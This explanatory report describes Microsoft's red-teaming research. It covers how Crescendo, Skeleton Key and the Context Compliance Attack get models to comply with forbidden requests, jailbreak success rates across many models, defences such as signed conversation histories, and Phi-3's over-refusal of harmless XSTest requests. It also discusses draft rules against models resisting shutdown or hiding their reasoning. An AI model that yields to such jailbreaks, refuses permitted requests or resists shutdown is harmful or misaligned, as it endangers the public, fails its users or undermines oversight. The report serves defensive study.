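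A language model represents each token it reads as a list of numbers (4,096 in this case) that depends on the token and the text before it. The researchers trained a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the representations of harmful replies from those of harmless ones. Each training example was a single question and answer. On new examples of this kind, the probe was right more than 99% of the time.

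They then applied the probe to the final, harmful reply in each Crescendo conversation, keeping the reply the same and changing only how much of the earlier conversation the model received. As they included more, the probe tended to label fewer tokens harmful. The biggest drop usually came from adding one earlier exchange. When they replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same harmful content, the share of tokens labeled harmful rose considerably.

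Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that no message contains explicitly harmful context, so the model's representations stay in a region associated with harmless text. By the last message, the model has all the context it needs to produce the forbidden answer but still represents it as benign. Its ordinary refusals and circuit breakers don't activate because both were trained to respond to requests that immediately look harmful.

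The study also tested how much the model's own replies matter. Pasting the whole conversation into a single user message gave almost the same result as the real conversation, even though the model no longer appeared to have written the replies. This weakens the comparison with the foot-in-the-door effect, in which a person may feel bound by having agreed to something earlier. Hiding the content of the replies made the final answer look more harmful in some cases, but made much less difference in others, where the user's messages seemed to account for most of the effect.

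The explanation is plausible but far from proven. The detailed analysis covers five conversations and two closely related small models. The researchers trained the probe only on single exchanges, and they acknowledge that it may be detecting some other difference between a short exchange and a long conversation. Ordinary conversations of the same length would have been a useful control. All five attacks succeeded, so the study cannot show whether failed attacks produce the same shift. A stronger test would be to change the representations directly and check whether the model starts refusing.

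### Newer models

GPT-4 and the first Gemini Pro are now old, so the 2024 success rates are mainly of historical interest. Zhang and colleagues ran Crescendo against 21 models using the same 159 HarmBench requests, a limited budget and one judge. The table shows some of their results.

| Model | Crescendo success rate |
|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 87.4% |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.0% |
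| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 49.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.8% |
| GPT-5 | 25.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% |

OpenAI evidently made a lot of progress between GPT-4o and GPT-5, but Gemini 3 Pro failed on most of the requests more than a year and a half after Microsoft told Google about the attack. The rates for commercial models may reflect the filters around them as well as their training. Rates also depend on the choice of judge, and GPT-5's fell to 18.3% when Zhang and colleagues required three judges to agree.

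Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compared single-message and multi-turn attacks on models available only as a service. With multi-turn attacks, the success rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4. A company that tested GPT-5.4 only with single messages would therefore have measured about a ninth of the multi-turn rate. Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn rate was almost 45 percentage points lower with its reasoning mode on.

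However, conversations are not always more dangerous than single prompts. Cisco recommends a manual review before deployment if a model's single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points. According to longform.social, eight models had a gap that large, and three of them did better in the multi-turn tests. A good result on one kind of test does not guarantee a good result on the other, so developers need to run both.

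The largest AI companies now pay attention to long conversations. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* calls the model significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59%, but this figure is not specific to conversations. OpenAI also says it has improved how its safeguards handle context across conversations. That could help against an attacker who splits a request between several chats, which a filter limited to one conversation would miss.

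Anthropic includes multi-turn tests in its standard safety evaluations, and the results have changed little between recent models. It found that Claude Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5, and Opus 5 about as well as Opus 4.8. Safety instructions in the system prompt improved how Opus 5 handled harmful requests, both in single messages and in multi-turn conversations.

Outside tests also suggest that newer models are not necessarily safer. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Franco used two automated attacks on three Anthropic models. One attack rewrites the prompt after each refusal and tries again, and the other makes a single attempt with a persuasively rephrased request. Neither builds up a conversation as Crescendo does. Together they succeeded on 5.8% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 2.7% against the newer Fable 5, but on 8.2%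 against its successor, Fable 5.1. Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the increase.

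## Skeleton Key and the Context Compliance Attack

A Crescendo attacker has to hold a conversation and adapt to the model's replies. Microsoft has also named and published two jailbreaks that take less work. Skeleton Key (June 2024) persuades a model to relax its rules. The Context Compliance Attack (March 2025) exploits the way many services keep track of a conversation.

### Skeleton Key

With Skeleton Key, the user persuades a chatbot to answer forbidden requests with a warning attached instead of refusing them. According to Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique*, a model that accepts this change will answer direct requests for any kind of content, whereas Crescendo has to approach each goal indirectly. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a report by the think tank CNAS, calls jailbreaks "universal" when the same added text unlocks many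 different requests.

Microsoft tested Skeleton Key in April and May 2024 and lists seven models on which it worked: Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct, Google's Gemini Pro, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Cohere's Command R Plus. The requests covered explosives, biological weapons, political content, self-harm, racism, drugs, graphic sex and violence. Microsoft says all seven complied fully, adding only a warning.

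GPT-4 was a partial exception. It resisted the persuasion in a user message but gave in when the same text was in the system prompt. Most products built on GPT-4 don't let users write the system prompt, though anyone using the API can. Microsoft concluded that GPT-4's ability to tell system prompts from user messages was making it harder for attackers to override its behavior. If so, the protection did not fully carry over to the newer GPT-4o, which is on the list of seven.

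The Skeleton Key blog post is much less detailed than the Crescendo paper. Microsoft doesn't report how many requests it sent, how often each model complied, who judged the answers, or whether specialists checked the answers about weapons. The post supports the claim that the attack could work on these seven models in mid-2024, but not any ranking of them or any estimate of how reliable the attack was. Journalists also tried the attack after Microsoft announced it. TechRadar's *AI models could be hacked* quotes a refusal that cited guidelines against helping with dangerous or illegal items, but a single refusal is also weak evidence.

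### A conversation history that the user can edit

A language model does not remember a conversation between messages, so it has to receive the whole conversation again each time the user writes something. ChatGPT and Copilot store the conversation on their own servers. Many services that sell access to a model through a programming interface instead rely on the customer's software to send the conversation with every request, so they don't have to store it.

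The customer's software can therefore send a record of a conversation that never took place. *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) showed that a model will often continue to cooperate if the invented record makes it appear to have cooperated already. The attack doesn't need elaborate wording or heavy computation.

Whether a model is exposed depends on whether the service around it lets users edit the conversation history. The attack worked on GPT-4o through its API, but a ChatGPT user cannot edit the history that OpenAI stores. A shop that builds a chatbot on GPT-4o can likewise protect it from customers by keeping the history on its own server, although the shop's programmers could still send the model an altered history.

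Russinovich and Salem chose 11 tasks, including a profane rant about inflation, a white nationalist manifesto, ransomware, and recipes for ricin and methamphetamine. They tried each task up to five times per model, counted the task as a success if any try worked, and checked every output by hand. Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, gives results for 20 models on ten of the tasks.

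| Models | Tasks completed, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Qwen2.5 7B, Yi 1.5 9B and 34B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2 Flash | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 32B and 72B, QwQ 32B, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9 |
| o3-mini | 8 |
| Phi-4, o1 | 7 |
| DeepSeek R1 (distilled into Llama 70B) | 6 |
| Llama 2 7B and 70B | 0 |

That makes 162 successes in 200 combinations. The individual results are less certain than the overall pattern because the paper and the post disagree in places. For example, all four OpenAI models resisted the request for a pipe-bomb manual in the paper, but all four complied in the post.

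Counting the best of five tries also hides differences in reliability. Russinovich and Salem say most tasks succeeded on the first try, so the success rates per try were probably high, but they give no figures.

They also don't report what happened when they simply asked each model the same thing five times. This control matters because repeating a request can be enough to get a success, as Chouldechova and colleagues found with Llama 2. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 answers to each unaltered harmful request in a set. Even with a judge much stricter than keyword matching, they found at least one success for half of the requests. Five tries would yield fewer accidental successes than 100, and such successes are unlikely to explain most of the results for ricin or ransomware, though they might explain some of the results for the profane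 rant.

### Storing the history or signing it

One of the two remedies Russinovich and Salem propose is for the provider to keep the history on its own server and ignore any version the customer sends. This is simple, but storing every conversation costs money.

The other remedy is a cryptographic signature. After each reply, the service uses a secret key to compute a short code from the conversation so far and sends it to the customer with the reply. When the customer sends the conversation back with the next request, the service checks the code against the text. If anyone has changed a word, the code won't match and the service can reject the request. The customer doesn't have the key, so they can't compute a valid code for an invented conversation. The signature has to cover the order of the messages as well as their text, or an attacker could rearrange genuine messages.

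Neither remedy helps much with a model that people run on their own computers, such as Microsoft's Phi-4, because they control everything it receives. Russinovich and Salem suggest changing such models so that they reject any conversation history without a valid signature. This seems hard to enforce, because someone who has the weights could retrain the model to ignore the check.

Strict checking also blocks developers who write part of a model's side of the conversation for innocent reasons, such as showing it what format to use. A provider that accepts only genuine histories has to offer them another way to do this.

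### Learned weaknesses and design flaws

The two attacks require different kinds of repair. Skeleton Key exploits what a model has learned about when to refuse, so there is no hand-written rule to correct. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that machine-learning vulnerabilities are often harder to identify precisely than ordinary software flaws because data, rather than a programmer's logic, shapes the model. CNAS argues that a model can only approximate the boundary between requests it should refuse and those it should answer, so some exploitable gaps will always remain. More training and better filters can make these gaps harder to find.

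A provider can block the Context Compliance Attack much more completely than Skeleton Key, because ordinary software can always reject conversations that never happened, whatever the model has learned.

The distinction is somewhat blurred. Both Llama 2 models resisted every task even though Russinovich and Salem could edit their histories too, so training evidently affects how readily a model accepts a forged history. (Crescendo had worked on Llama 2 70B, so these models were not simply hard to jailbreak.) Design also matters for Skeleton Key, since a product built on GPT-4 could block the attack by not letting users write the system prompt. A signature proves only that a conversation is genuine, so it doesn't stop Crescendo, where the model really did write all of its earlier replies.

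### Whether the attacks still work

The closest later evidence on Skeleton Key comes from tests of similar attacks. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco tried fixed templates, such as encodings and role-play, almost 47,000 times each on two Anthropic models. The templates worked in 0.17% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. A single persuasively rephrased request, which is perhaps closer to Skeleton Key, worked in 3.0% of attempts against Opus 4.8, 0.4% against Fable 5 and 7.6% against the newer Fable 5.1. It therefore seems that well-known wordings have lost most of their effectiveness against these models but persuasion in general has not.

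Broader tests have had similar results. *JailMeter* (2026) retested 11 published jailbreaks on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that they were generally less successful on newer models. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), jailbreaks raised the average share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. Three of the models, including Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers with the jailbreaks than without them, possibly because an obvious jailbreak makes a request easier to recognize as suspicious.

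Whether a model accepts a forged history depends largely on the provider. In 2026, Kien Do, a software developer at TrendAI Research, tested a related weakness in which the customer's software supplies the start of the model's next reply. OpenAI, Amazon's Bedrock service and Anthropic's Claude 4.6 models now reject such input, but popular programs for running models on one's own servers accept it by default. Microsoft's Azure also accepted it in Do's tests, though the attack worked in only 1.4% of attempts against GPT-4o there.

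Some models can also detect forgeries themselves. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Wang, Mahajan and colleagues inserted invented text into models' side of a conversation, then asked the models whether someone else had written any of it. When the text contradicted Claude Opus 4.5's usual preferences, the model detected it in 9–35% of cases, depending on the type of forgery, and it never misidentified its own text as forged. When the researchers invented a complete earlier reply, the model returned to its usual answer without detecting the forgery in another 28% of cases. The questions were harmless, such as whether it preferred independent or blockbuster games, so the results don't show how well the model would resist a forged conversation about weapons. With detection rates this low, a provider would still be better off checking the conversation history itself.

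### Telling other developers first

Microsoft told the affected vendors about Skeleton Key privately and gave them time to fix it before publishing its post, a practice called coordinated disclosure. It had done the same with Crescendo two months earlier. Microsoft also set up Prompt Shields to block Skeleton Key on the models it manages in Azure, and updated the software behind its Copilot assistants. It did not publish success rates from before and after these changes.

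Neither the paper nor the post on the Context Compliance Attack mentions notifying other developers in advance. Copilot needed no fix because it already kept conversation history on the server. For other systems, Microsoft recommended its Azure content filters as an extra layer. It added both this attack and Skeleton Key to PyRIT so that developers could test their own products.

Microsoft can reach the right people at Google or Anthropic more easily than most researchers can. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025, with redacted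 evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

### The argument over publishing jailbreaks

Microsoft says it published the Context Compliance Attack to raise awareness and encourage designers to add safeguards. This is a good reason here, because thousands of companies build products on other companies' models, and private notice to a few large vendors would not reach them. Publishing the code also lets other researchers use it in tests. Two months later, *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) used Russinovich and Salem's implementation in work on safety benchmarks.

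The main argument against publishing is that attackers read the same posts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want more disclosure overall, but they warn against openly posting a powerful jailbreak before developers have patched it, because people could use it to collect dangerous information. A patch may never fully fix a learned weakness like the one behind Skeleton Key, and Meta cannot update the copies of Llama 3 that people have already downloaded.

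A severity scale that Anthropic drafted in 2026 accounts for this. It rates jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks by how much they add to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks they work on, how easily someone can turn them into a working attack, and how easily attackers can find them. A public technique gets the full score on the last measure, so publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity. However, a jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's abilities stays at the lowest level even if it is public. Quartz (2026) lists Microsoft among the companies working on the scale, although Microsoft had argued in 2024 that jailbreaks should have no severity of their own.

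The scale followed a dispute over an unpublished jailbreak. In June 2026, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken Claude Fable 5. The Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic temporarily withdrew it for everyone. CNAS notes that the jailbreak's severity was still disputed weeks later. Keeping a jailbreak secret makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the response is proportionate.

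Another objection is that most jailbreak papers teach researchers little. In a 2025 essay for ICLR Blogposts, Rando argues that the field has become a competition for slightly higher success rates, and that patching one attack leaves the underlying vulnerability in place. Rando would still welcome papers that reveal a new kind of weakness. The Context Compliance Attack comes closer to this standard than Skeleton Key because it led to a specific change that providers could make. But it was not entirely new, since Wang and colleagues trace attacks that attribute made-up statements to a model back to 2023.

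Secrecy can also go too far. Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticize OpenAI's and Anthropic's bug bounty programs for biological and chemical weapons because participants can't discuss jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after it has fixed them. They propose that researchers keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential but be allowed to describe their work in general terms once the jailbreak is fixed or a deadline passes. In the long run, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them and notify every affected developer at once. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute have also backed disclosure programs for jailbreaks but left open how public they should be, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

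By Barton-Cooper and Gleave's standard, Microsoft disclosed more about Skeleton Key than it needed to. Its post included an example of the attack's wording, which vendors already had and the public did not need in order to understand the risk. Måløy, by contrast, withheld the wording of the Word worm. Withholding details of the Context Compliance Attack would have achieved less, because anyone who knows that a service trusts the customer's version of a conversation can work out most of the attack.

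## The break-fix safety cycle for Phi-3

A company that runs a model on its own servers can check conversation histories, filter replies and fix problems after release. It loses most of these protections once people can download the model's weights, as they can with Microsoft's Phi family of small language models. In April 2024 Microsoft introduced Phi-3-mini, Phi-3-small and Phi-3-medium, with 3.8, 7 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). The smallest can run on a phone, with no Microsoft filter between the user and the model.

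Refusals therefore have to come from the weights. Microsoft advises developers who build on Phi-3 to add their own filters, but someone using the model privately can leave them out. Further training can also undo the refusals, as Microsoft (2026) showed, so safety training mainly protects against misuse by people who use the model as released.

In July 2024 Microsoft published its method for training these refusals. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues, 2024) describes the break-fix cycle that the AI Red Team later recommended for AI systems in general. The paper's contributors include the developers who trained the models and 17 members of the red team.

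### The five stages

The cycle starts with training data. The developers took public collections of safety-related requests and answers, had GPT-4 write new answers, and turned some of the questions into instructions. They also created their own datasets to address failures the red team had reported.

The second stage is post-training, which has two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model receives requests with good answers and learns to imitate the answers. In direct preference optimization, each request comes with two answers, one better than the other. Training makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, using an earlier copy of the model as a reference to keep the model from changing too much. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, this step also shows the model what to avoid. The developers mixed safety data with ordinary training data in both steps.

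In the third stage, the developers run benchmarks for safety and general quality. They train several versions on different mixtures of data and choose which ones to send to the red team, which then attacks them. Finally, the developers use the benchmark results and the red team's findings to decide which weaknesses the next round of data should address. Haider and colleagues repeated the cycle several times but don't say exactly how many.

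They also don't follow any single harm category from round to round, but phishing, which the red team tested, can illustrate a possible round. Suppose the first dataset pairs requests for scam emails with refusals. After fine-tuning, the model refuses when someone asks for an email designed to steal bank passwords. The preference data reinforces this with pairs of answers, such as a finished scam email and a refusal that offers to explain how to spot scams.

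This version does well on the benchmarks, so the developers pass it to the red team. A tester chats with it for a while about security training for employees, and it eventually writes a convincing scam email. The developers add examples in which the request comes late in a conversation and the preferred answer is still a refusal. They also need harmless requests about phishing, or the next version might refuse to help a bank warn its customers. That version then has to go through all the tests again, because the fix could have made the model worse at something else.

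### How the red team attacked Phi-3

The red team played two kinds of user. A low-skilled adversary asks for harmful content directly, while an intermediate adversary tries to get around the model's guardrails with widely known methods. In each role, the team tested the model with single messages and with conversations of five or eight turns.

| | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled adversary | Direct requests in English | Requests from an attacking model (GPT-4), automated with PyRIT |
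| Intermediate adversary | The same requests, disguised with common encodings or public jailbreaks | Manual attacks that first get the model to agree to other requests, or escalate gradually as Crescendo does |

The harm categories included current events, phishing and cybersecurity, fairness and bias, hate speech, sexual content and violence. The testers checked PyRIT's automated scores by hand and corrected them where necessary, which should have removed many of the judging errors that affect fully automated tests.

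Haider and colleagues chose the two adversaries to represent the most common ways users might get harmful content. This is sensible for a chatbot, but people who download Phi-3 can also use gradient-based attacks or train the model further. The four scenarios include neither, so the results provide little evidence about what an expert determined to misuse the weights could do.

### A 75% reduction

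To measure the effect of the whole cycle, the Phi-3 team ran a set of the red team's prompts on the models before and after several rounds. Harmful content fell by 75% on average. The team plotted the share of harmful responses for each category but cautioned that these shares are inflated because the red team wrote the prompts to produce harmful answers.

The reduction is relative, so a drop in harmful answers from 40% to 10% of responses would count the same as a drop from 4% to 1%. It also applies only to that set of prompts. Microsoft shortened the result when it promoted Phi-3 to Azure customers, writing that the method "significantly reduced harmful content by 75%". A customer could easily take this to mean their own users would see 75% less harmful content, which nobody had measured.

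The red team ran the same tests on competing models, but the published comparisons come from benchmarks. In one benchmark, GPT-4 plays a hostile user over several turns and scores the replies for severity from 0 to 7. The first four rows of the table give the percentage of replies that reached a severity of 3 for the two rows on harmful text and 1 for the other two. The last two rows come from XSTest, a public test of whether models refuse the right requests.

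| | Phi-3-mini | Phi-3-small | Phi-3-medium | Phi-2 | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing harmful text | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Summarizing harmful text | 10.0 | 11.0 | 11.2 | 14.4 | 22.3 | 10.3 | 8.2 |
| Giving out protected third-party content | 24.0 | 25.3 | 25.1 | 24.0 | 56.2 | 38.3 | 37.3 |
| Jailbreak | 12.3 | 10.7 | 11.1 | 15.0 | 15.6 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
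| Harmful requests refused (higher is better) | 75.0 | 96.5 | 79.0 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 95.5 | 81.5 |
| Harmless requests refused (lower is better) | 23.2 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 21.6 | 2.4 |

Haider and colleagues conclude that Phi-3 did as well as the other models or better in every scenario of the multi-turn benchmark. That is fair for most scenarios, but Llama 3 had the lowest rate for summarizing harmful text. No Phi-3 model beat Gemma by more than 0.7 percentage points on jailbreaks, and Phi-3-mini did slightly worse. Haider and colleagues don't report the number of conversations, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

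Phi-3-mini's improvement over Phi-2, the previous generation, varied by test. Phi-3-mini refused 75% of XSTest's harmful requests, compared with 1.5% for Phi-2, and its rate for continuing harmful text was about three-quarters lower. But its jailbreak rate was only 18% lower, and its rate for protected content was the same. The two models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of safety training. Still, it suggests that a model can improve greatly on direct requests without improving as much against persistent users.

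GPT-4 also wrote some of the training answers, simulated the attacker and judged the benchmark. A model used as a judge may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own, which would favor Phi-3 over models trained on other data. Human graders who didn't know which model had written each reply could have checked for this bias.

The remaining benchmarks mostly test whether a model recognizes harm. On ToxiGen, a collection of 274,000 machine-written statements for testing hate speech detection, the Phi-3 models scored between 0.764 and 0.855, ahead of Mistral (0.677) and Gemma (0.572). The developers caution that some of these tests do not measure what a model writes, and a model that recognizes hate speech could still produce it on request.

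The results on fairness were mixed. One test changes a sensitive attribute in a prompt, such as gender, and checks whether the model's answer stays the same. Phi-3-mini scored 0.825, but Phi-3-small scored 0.589, the lowest of the six models tested and well below Gemma's 0.950. Phi-3-small was the best of the three Phi-3 models at refusing harmful requests, so doing well on refusals did not guarantee doing well on fairness.

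### Refusing harmless requests

A model can avoid all harmful answers by refusing everything, so a reduction in harmful content means little without a count of wrongly refused requests. XSTest has 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones, many of which sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process.

Phi-3-small refused 193 of the harmful requests but also 66 of the harmless ones. Phi-3-mini refused only 150 harmful requests and nearly as many harmless ones, 58. Phi-3-medium refused 158 harmful requests and 31 harmless ones.

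Haider and colleagues attribute this to a well-known trade-off in which models that refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones. However, Llama 3 refused 163 harmful requests and only 6 harmless ones, doing better than Phi-3-mini and Phi-3-medium on both counts. The paper describes Llama 3 as only slightly better than Phi-3-medium, although Phi-3-medium refused five times as many harmless requests. The trade-off is real, but Meta had evidently balanced it better in a model of similar size.

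These rates exaggerate the inconvenience for most users, because few everyday requests sound as suspicious as those in XSTest. If one request in a hundred did, and Phi-3-small answered all the others, it would wrongly refuse about one request in 400. The inconvenience would be greater for a nurse asking about overdoses or a teacher preparing a lesson on genocide.

The developers report wrongful refusals only for the finished models, so we can't tell how much the cycle increased them. They say they tracked general performance to make sure safety training did not reduce the quality of the models' answers. A count of wrongful refusals after each round would have shown whether the later rounds were still improving the model's judgment or mostly making it more cautious.

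### Did the cycle cause the improvement?

The red team that found the failures also supplied the prompts used to measure the improvement, and its reports shaped the training data. A model trained to refuse known attacks can score well on those attacks but have little protection against new ones. Suppose that 40 of 100 known prompts worked before training and 10 worked afterwards, a 75% reduction. On another 100 prompts that the red team had kept secret from the developers, the number that worked might fall only from 40 to 25, a 37.5% reduction.

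Haider and colleagues do not report such a test. They partly address the problem by keeping the red team separate from the developers and letting it choose harm categories that did not necessarily match the training data. The benchmarks provide a second check, but the developers also used them to choose between versions of the model, and repeated selection tends to favor versions that do well on those particular tests. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that no single set of metrics can capture all of a model's risks.

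The developers also claim that the cycle reduced many more risks than a single round of training typically does. This is plausible, since testers can only report a new version's failures once it exists. But each round also added data, and the developers could change the data mixture and the type of training. A fair comparison would train one model on all the final data at once and test it against the model that went through the rounds. If the two did equally well, the benefit would come from the red team's examples, and a company with a good collection of them could skip most of the rounds. The developers compared different data mixtures when choosing candidates, but the paper doesn't report how much each dataset helped.

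Microsoft was improving Phi-3 in other ways at the same time. It reported that the short-context Phi-3-mini's score for producing data in JSON format rose from 11.5 to 52.3 between the April and June 2024 versions. Changes like these could also affect safety, because a model that follows instructions better may follow a refusal policy more closely or, as the red team suspected of Phi-3, may be easier to jailbreak.

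Outsiders took no part in the published tests. In July 2023, Microsoft (2023) voluntarily committed to having independent experts red team any "new and highly capable foundation models" it trained itself, but Phi-3 was probably too small to count as highly capable. Because anyone can download Phi-3's weights, however, outside researchers can check the safety claims more thoroughly than they could for a model behind a commercial service.

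Researchers have since tried to automate the cycle. In 2026, fellows in an Anthropic program released A3, a system of AI agents that mitigates safety failures in existing models with less human involvement. Faster cycles would make secret test prompts more important, because an automated system can tune a model to a known set of attacks much faster than a human team can.

### Phi-3.5 and Phi-4

Microsoft's own tests of the next models provide some evidence on new attacks. In August 2024 the company announced Phi-3.5, which it had optimized for several languages. Testers fluent in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch attacked the larger of two new versions by hand and compared the results with English. The model typically refused direct requests and resisted well-known jailbreaks in all four languages. It refused slightly more often in English, but Haider and colleagues found no significant difference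 in how much harmful content it produced.

The model was still vulnerable to role-play over several turns, which the testers used to obtain sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in every language they tested, including English. The Phi-3 tests had already included hostile conversations, so the cycle had not produced general resistance to them. The red team also did little testing in less widely used languages, and the paper warns that safety training in English may transfer less well to them.

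Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from December 2024, went through a similar process. Microsoft's technical report describes the same automated conversations, a two-week red team exercise, and safety training on many of the same kinds of data. The testers again played both average and hostile users and found that Phi-4 behaved much like the Phi-3 models. The developers then trained it further to fix several risky behaviors. The red team also used gradients to compute attacks on Phi-3-medium, but these did not work on Phi-4. This is a weak test because Phi-4's weights are public, so an attacker could compute attacks on it directly.

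The later Context Compliance Attack was more successful. Phi-4 resisted it somewhat better than GPT-4o but still complied with most of the forbidden tasks. It had learned to refuse such requests but not to disregard an invented conversation.

The 2025 versions extended safety training to new kinds of input and output. Phi-4-multimodal accepts images and speech as well as text, so its developers had to consider requests that are never typed, such as the instructions in images that got past another model's refusals. Phi-4-reasoning writes out its reasoning before it answers, and its developers relied on supervised fine-tuning for safety. A refusal at the end is of limited use if the written reasoning already contains the dangerous information. Safety tests for both models therefore have to cover text and media that the original Phi-3 tests did not.

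### The Frontier Governance Framework

Microsoft's newer in-house models are named MAI, for Microsoft AI, the division led by Mustafa Suleyman. Suleyman announced seven of them at the company's 2026 Build conference, including its first reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, according to TechRadar's *We need an AI that places humanity first*. Microsoft's published safety material on these models describes rules and procedures more than repeated rounds of attack and repair. The company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* presents a case study of layered protections, including training and testing, for its image generators MAI-Image-1 and Image-2.

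A separate process covers the most capable models. In May 2024 Microsoft and fifteen other AI companies promised to manage the most serious risks of advanced AI. In February 2025 Microsoft published the first version of its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), which set risk thresholds for three capabilities: helping to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, helping with cyberattacks, and completing expert-level tasks without human help.

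The current version, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), begins with a screening test, in which Microsoft runs benchmarks of general abilities such as scientific reasoning and software engineering on any model that falls under frontier AI laws in the European Union, California or New York. Microsoft also screens a model after fine-tuning that uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original. Screening takes place during and after initial training, after post-training and before release, and then at least every six months.

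If a model shows frontier capabilities, specialists examine it more closely and rate each dangerous capability as low, medium, high or critical. They try to bring out its full abilities, for example by fine-tuning it for the task or connecting it to useful tools. For autonomy, a low rating means the model can do software tasks that take a person less than an hour, and a medium rating covers tasks of a few hours. The rating is high if the model can do several days' worth of general work or most coding at an expert level, and critical if it can fully automate AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labor.

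Microsoft may follow its ordinary release rules for a model rated low or medium risk. A model rated high or critical requires further protections that bring the risk down to medium or lower. If Microsoft cannot do this, it promises to pause development and deployment. Executive officers or their delegates make the final decision on release.

The framework and the Phi-3 cycle measure different things. Haider and colleagues counted how often a model gave harmful answers, including ones that were offensive but not especially dangerous. The framework concerns the worst things a model could help someone do, so even one successful attack could matter if it produced a workable plan for a biological weapon. Models as small as Phi-3 would almost certainly fall outside the framework because Microsoft deliberately leaves less capable models to its general AI rules.

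The methods still overlap, because refusal training is among the protections Microsoft may use to lower a model's rating. A model can qualify as low risk for weapons if it does not respond to requests about developing and delivering them. That could be reasonable for a model on Microsoft's servers, where the company can monitor use and block new jailbreaks. It would be much less reassuring for a model with downloadable weights, because someone could remove the refusals and the model would still have the knowledge.

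The 2026 version added two capabilities, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Microsoft has not yet set thresholds for either and is still researching how to test for them before release. Until it sets thresholds, readers cannot tell what finding would trigger the promised pause.

The framework is also less specific about the role of outsiders than the 2023 commitments. Microsoft promises to involve qualified third parties in ways that suit a model's risk, sometimes by giving them access to the model and sometimes only by having them review Microsoft's own tests. Microsoft's internal experts decide when to involve third parties, though these experts must be independent of the team that built the model. The agreements with the American and British government institutes could partly make up for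 this lack of specific commitments.

Such gaps are common in the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed companies' commitments before Microsoft's latest update and found median scores of 16–21% in four areas of risk management. Even a company that copied the strongest existing commitment on every criterion would have scored only 54%. These scores depend on the chosen criteria and measure what companies promise, which may differ from what they do.

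### A code of conduct for the MAI models

On September 14, 2026, Microsoft opened a public consultation with Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026). Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37-page draft Code of Conduct is meant to guide model development from 2027 onward. Suleyman called it a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026).

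According to Bishop (2026) in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, the draft forbids the company's in-house models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. It also sets out constraints and a chain of command. Its language is closer to that of AI alignment than to that of most of Microsoft's safety research, which deals with attackers and vulnerabilities. The draft follows from Microsoft AI's stated aim, in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, of building very capable systems that stay within limits and tend to specialize in particular problems.

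Developers still have to get models to follow these rules, and a break-fix cycle is one way to do it. To test Microsoft's draft rule against resisting shutdown, they could give an agent a long task, order it to stop halfway and count how often it complies, including when stopping means failing the task. A rule against hidden reasoning is harder to test, because the reasoning a model writes down may not be what produced its answer. Both rules concern human control, for which the Frontier Governance Framework still lacks thresholds, so Microsoft has not yet decided how much evidence of resistance to shutdown should stop a release.

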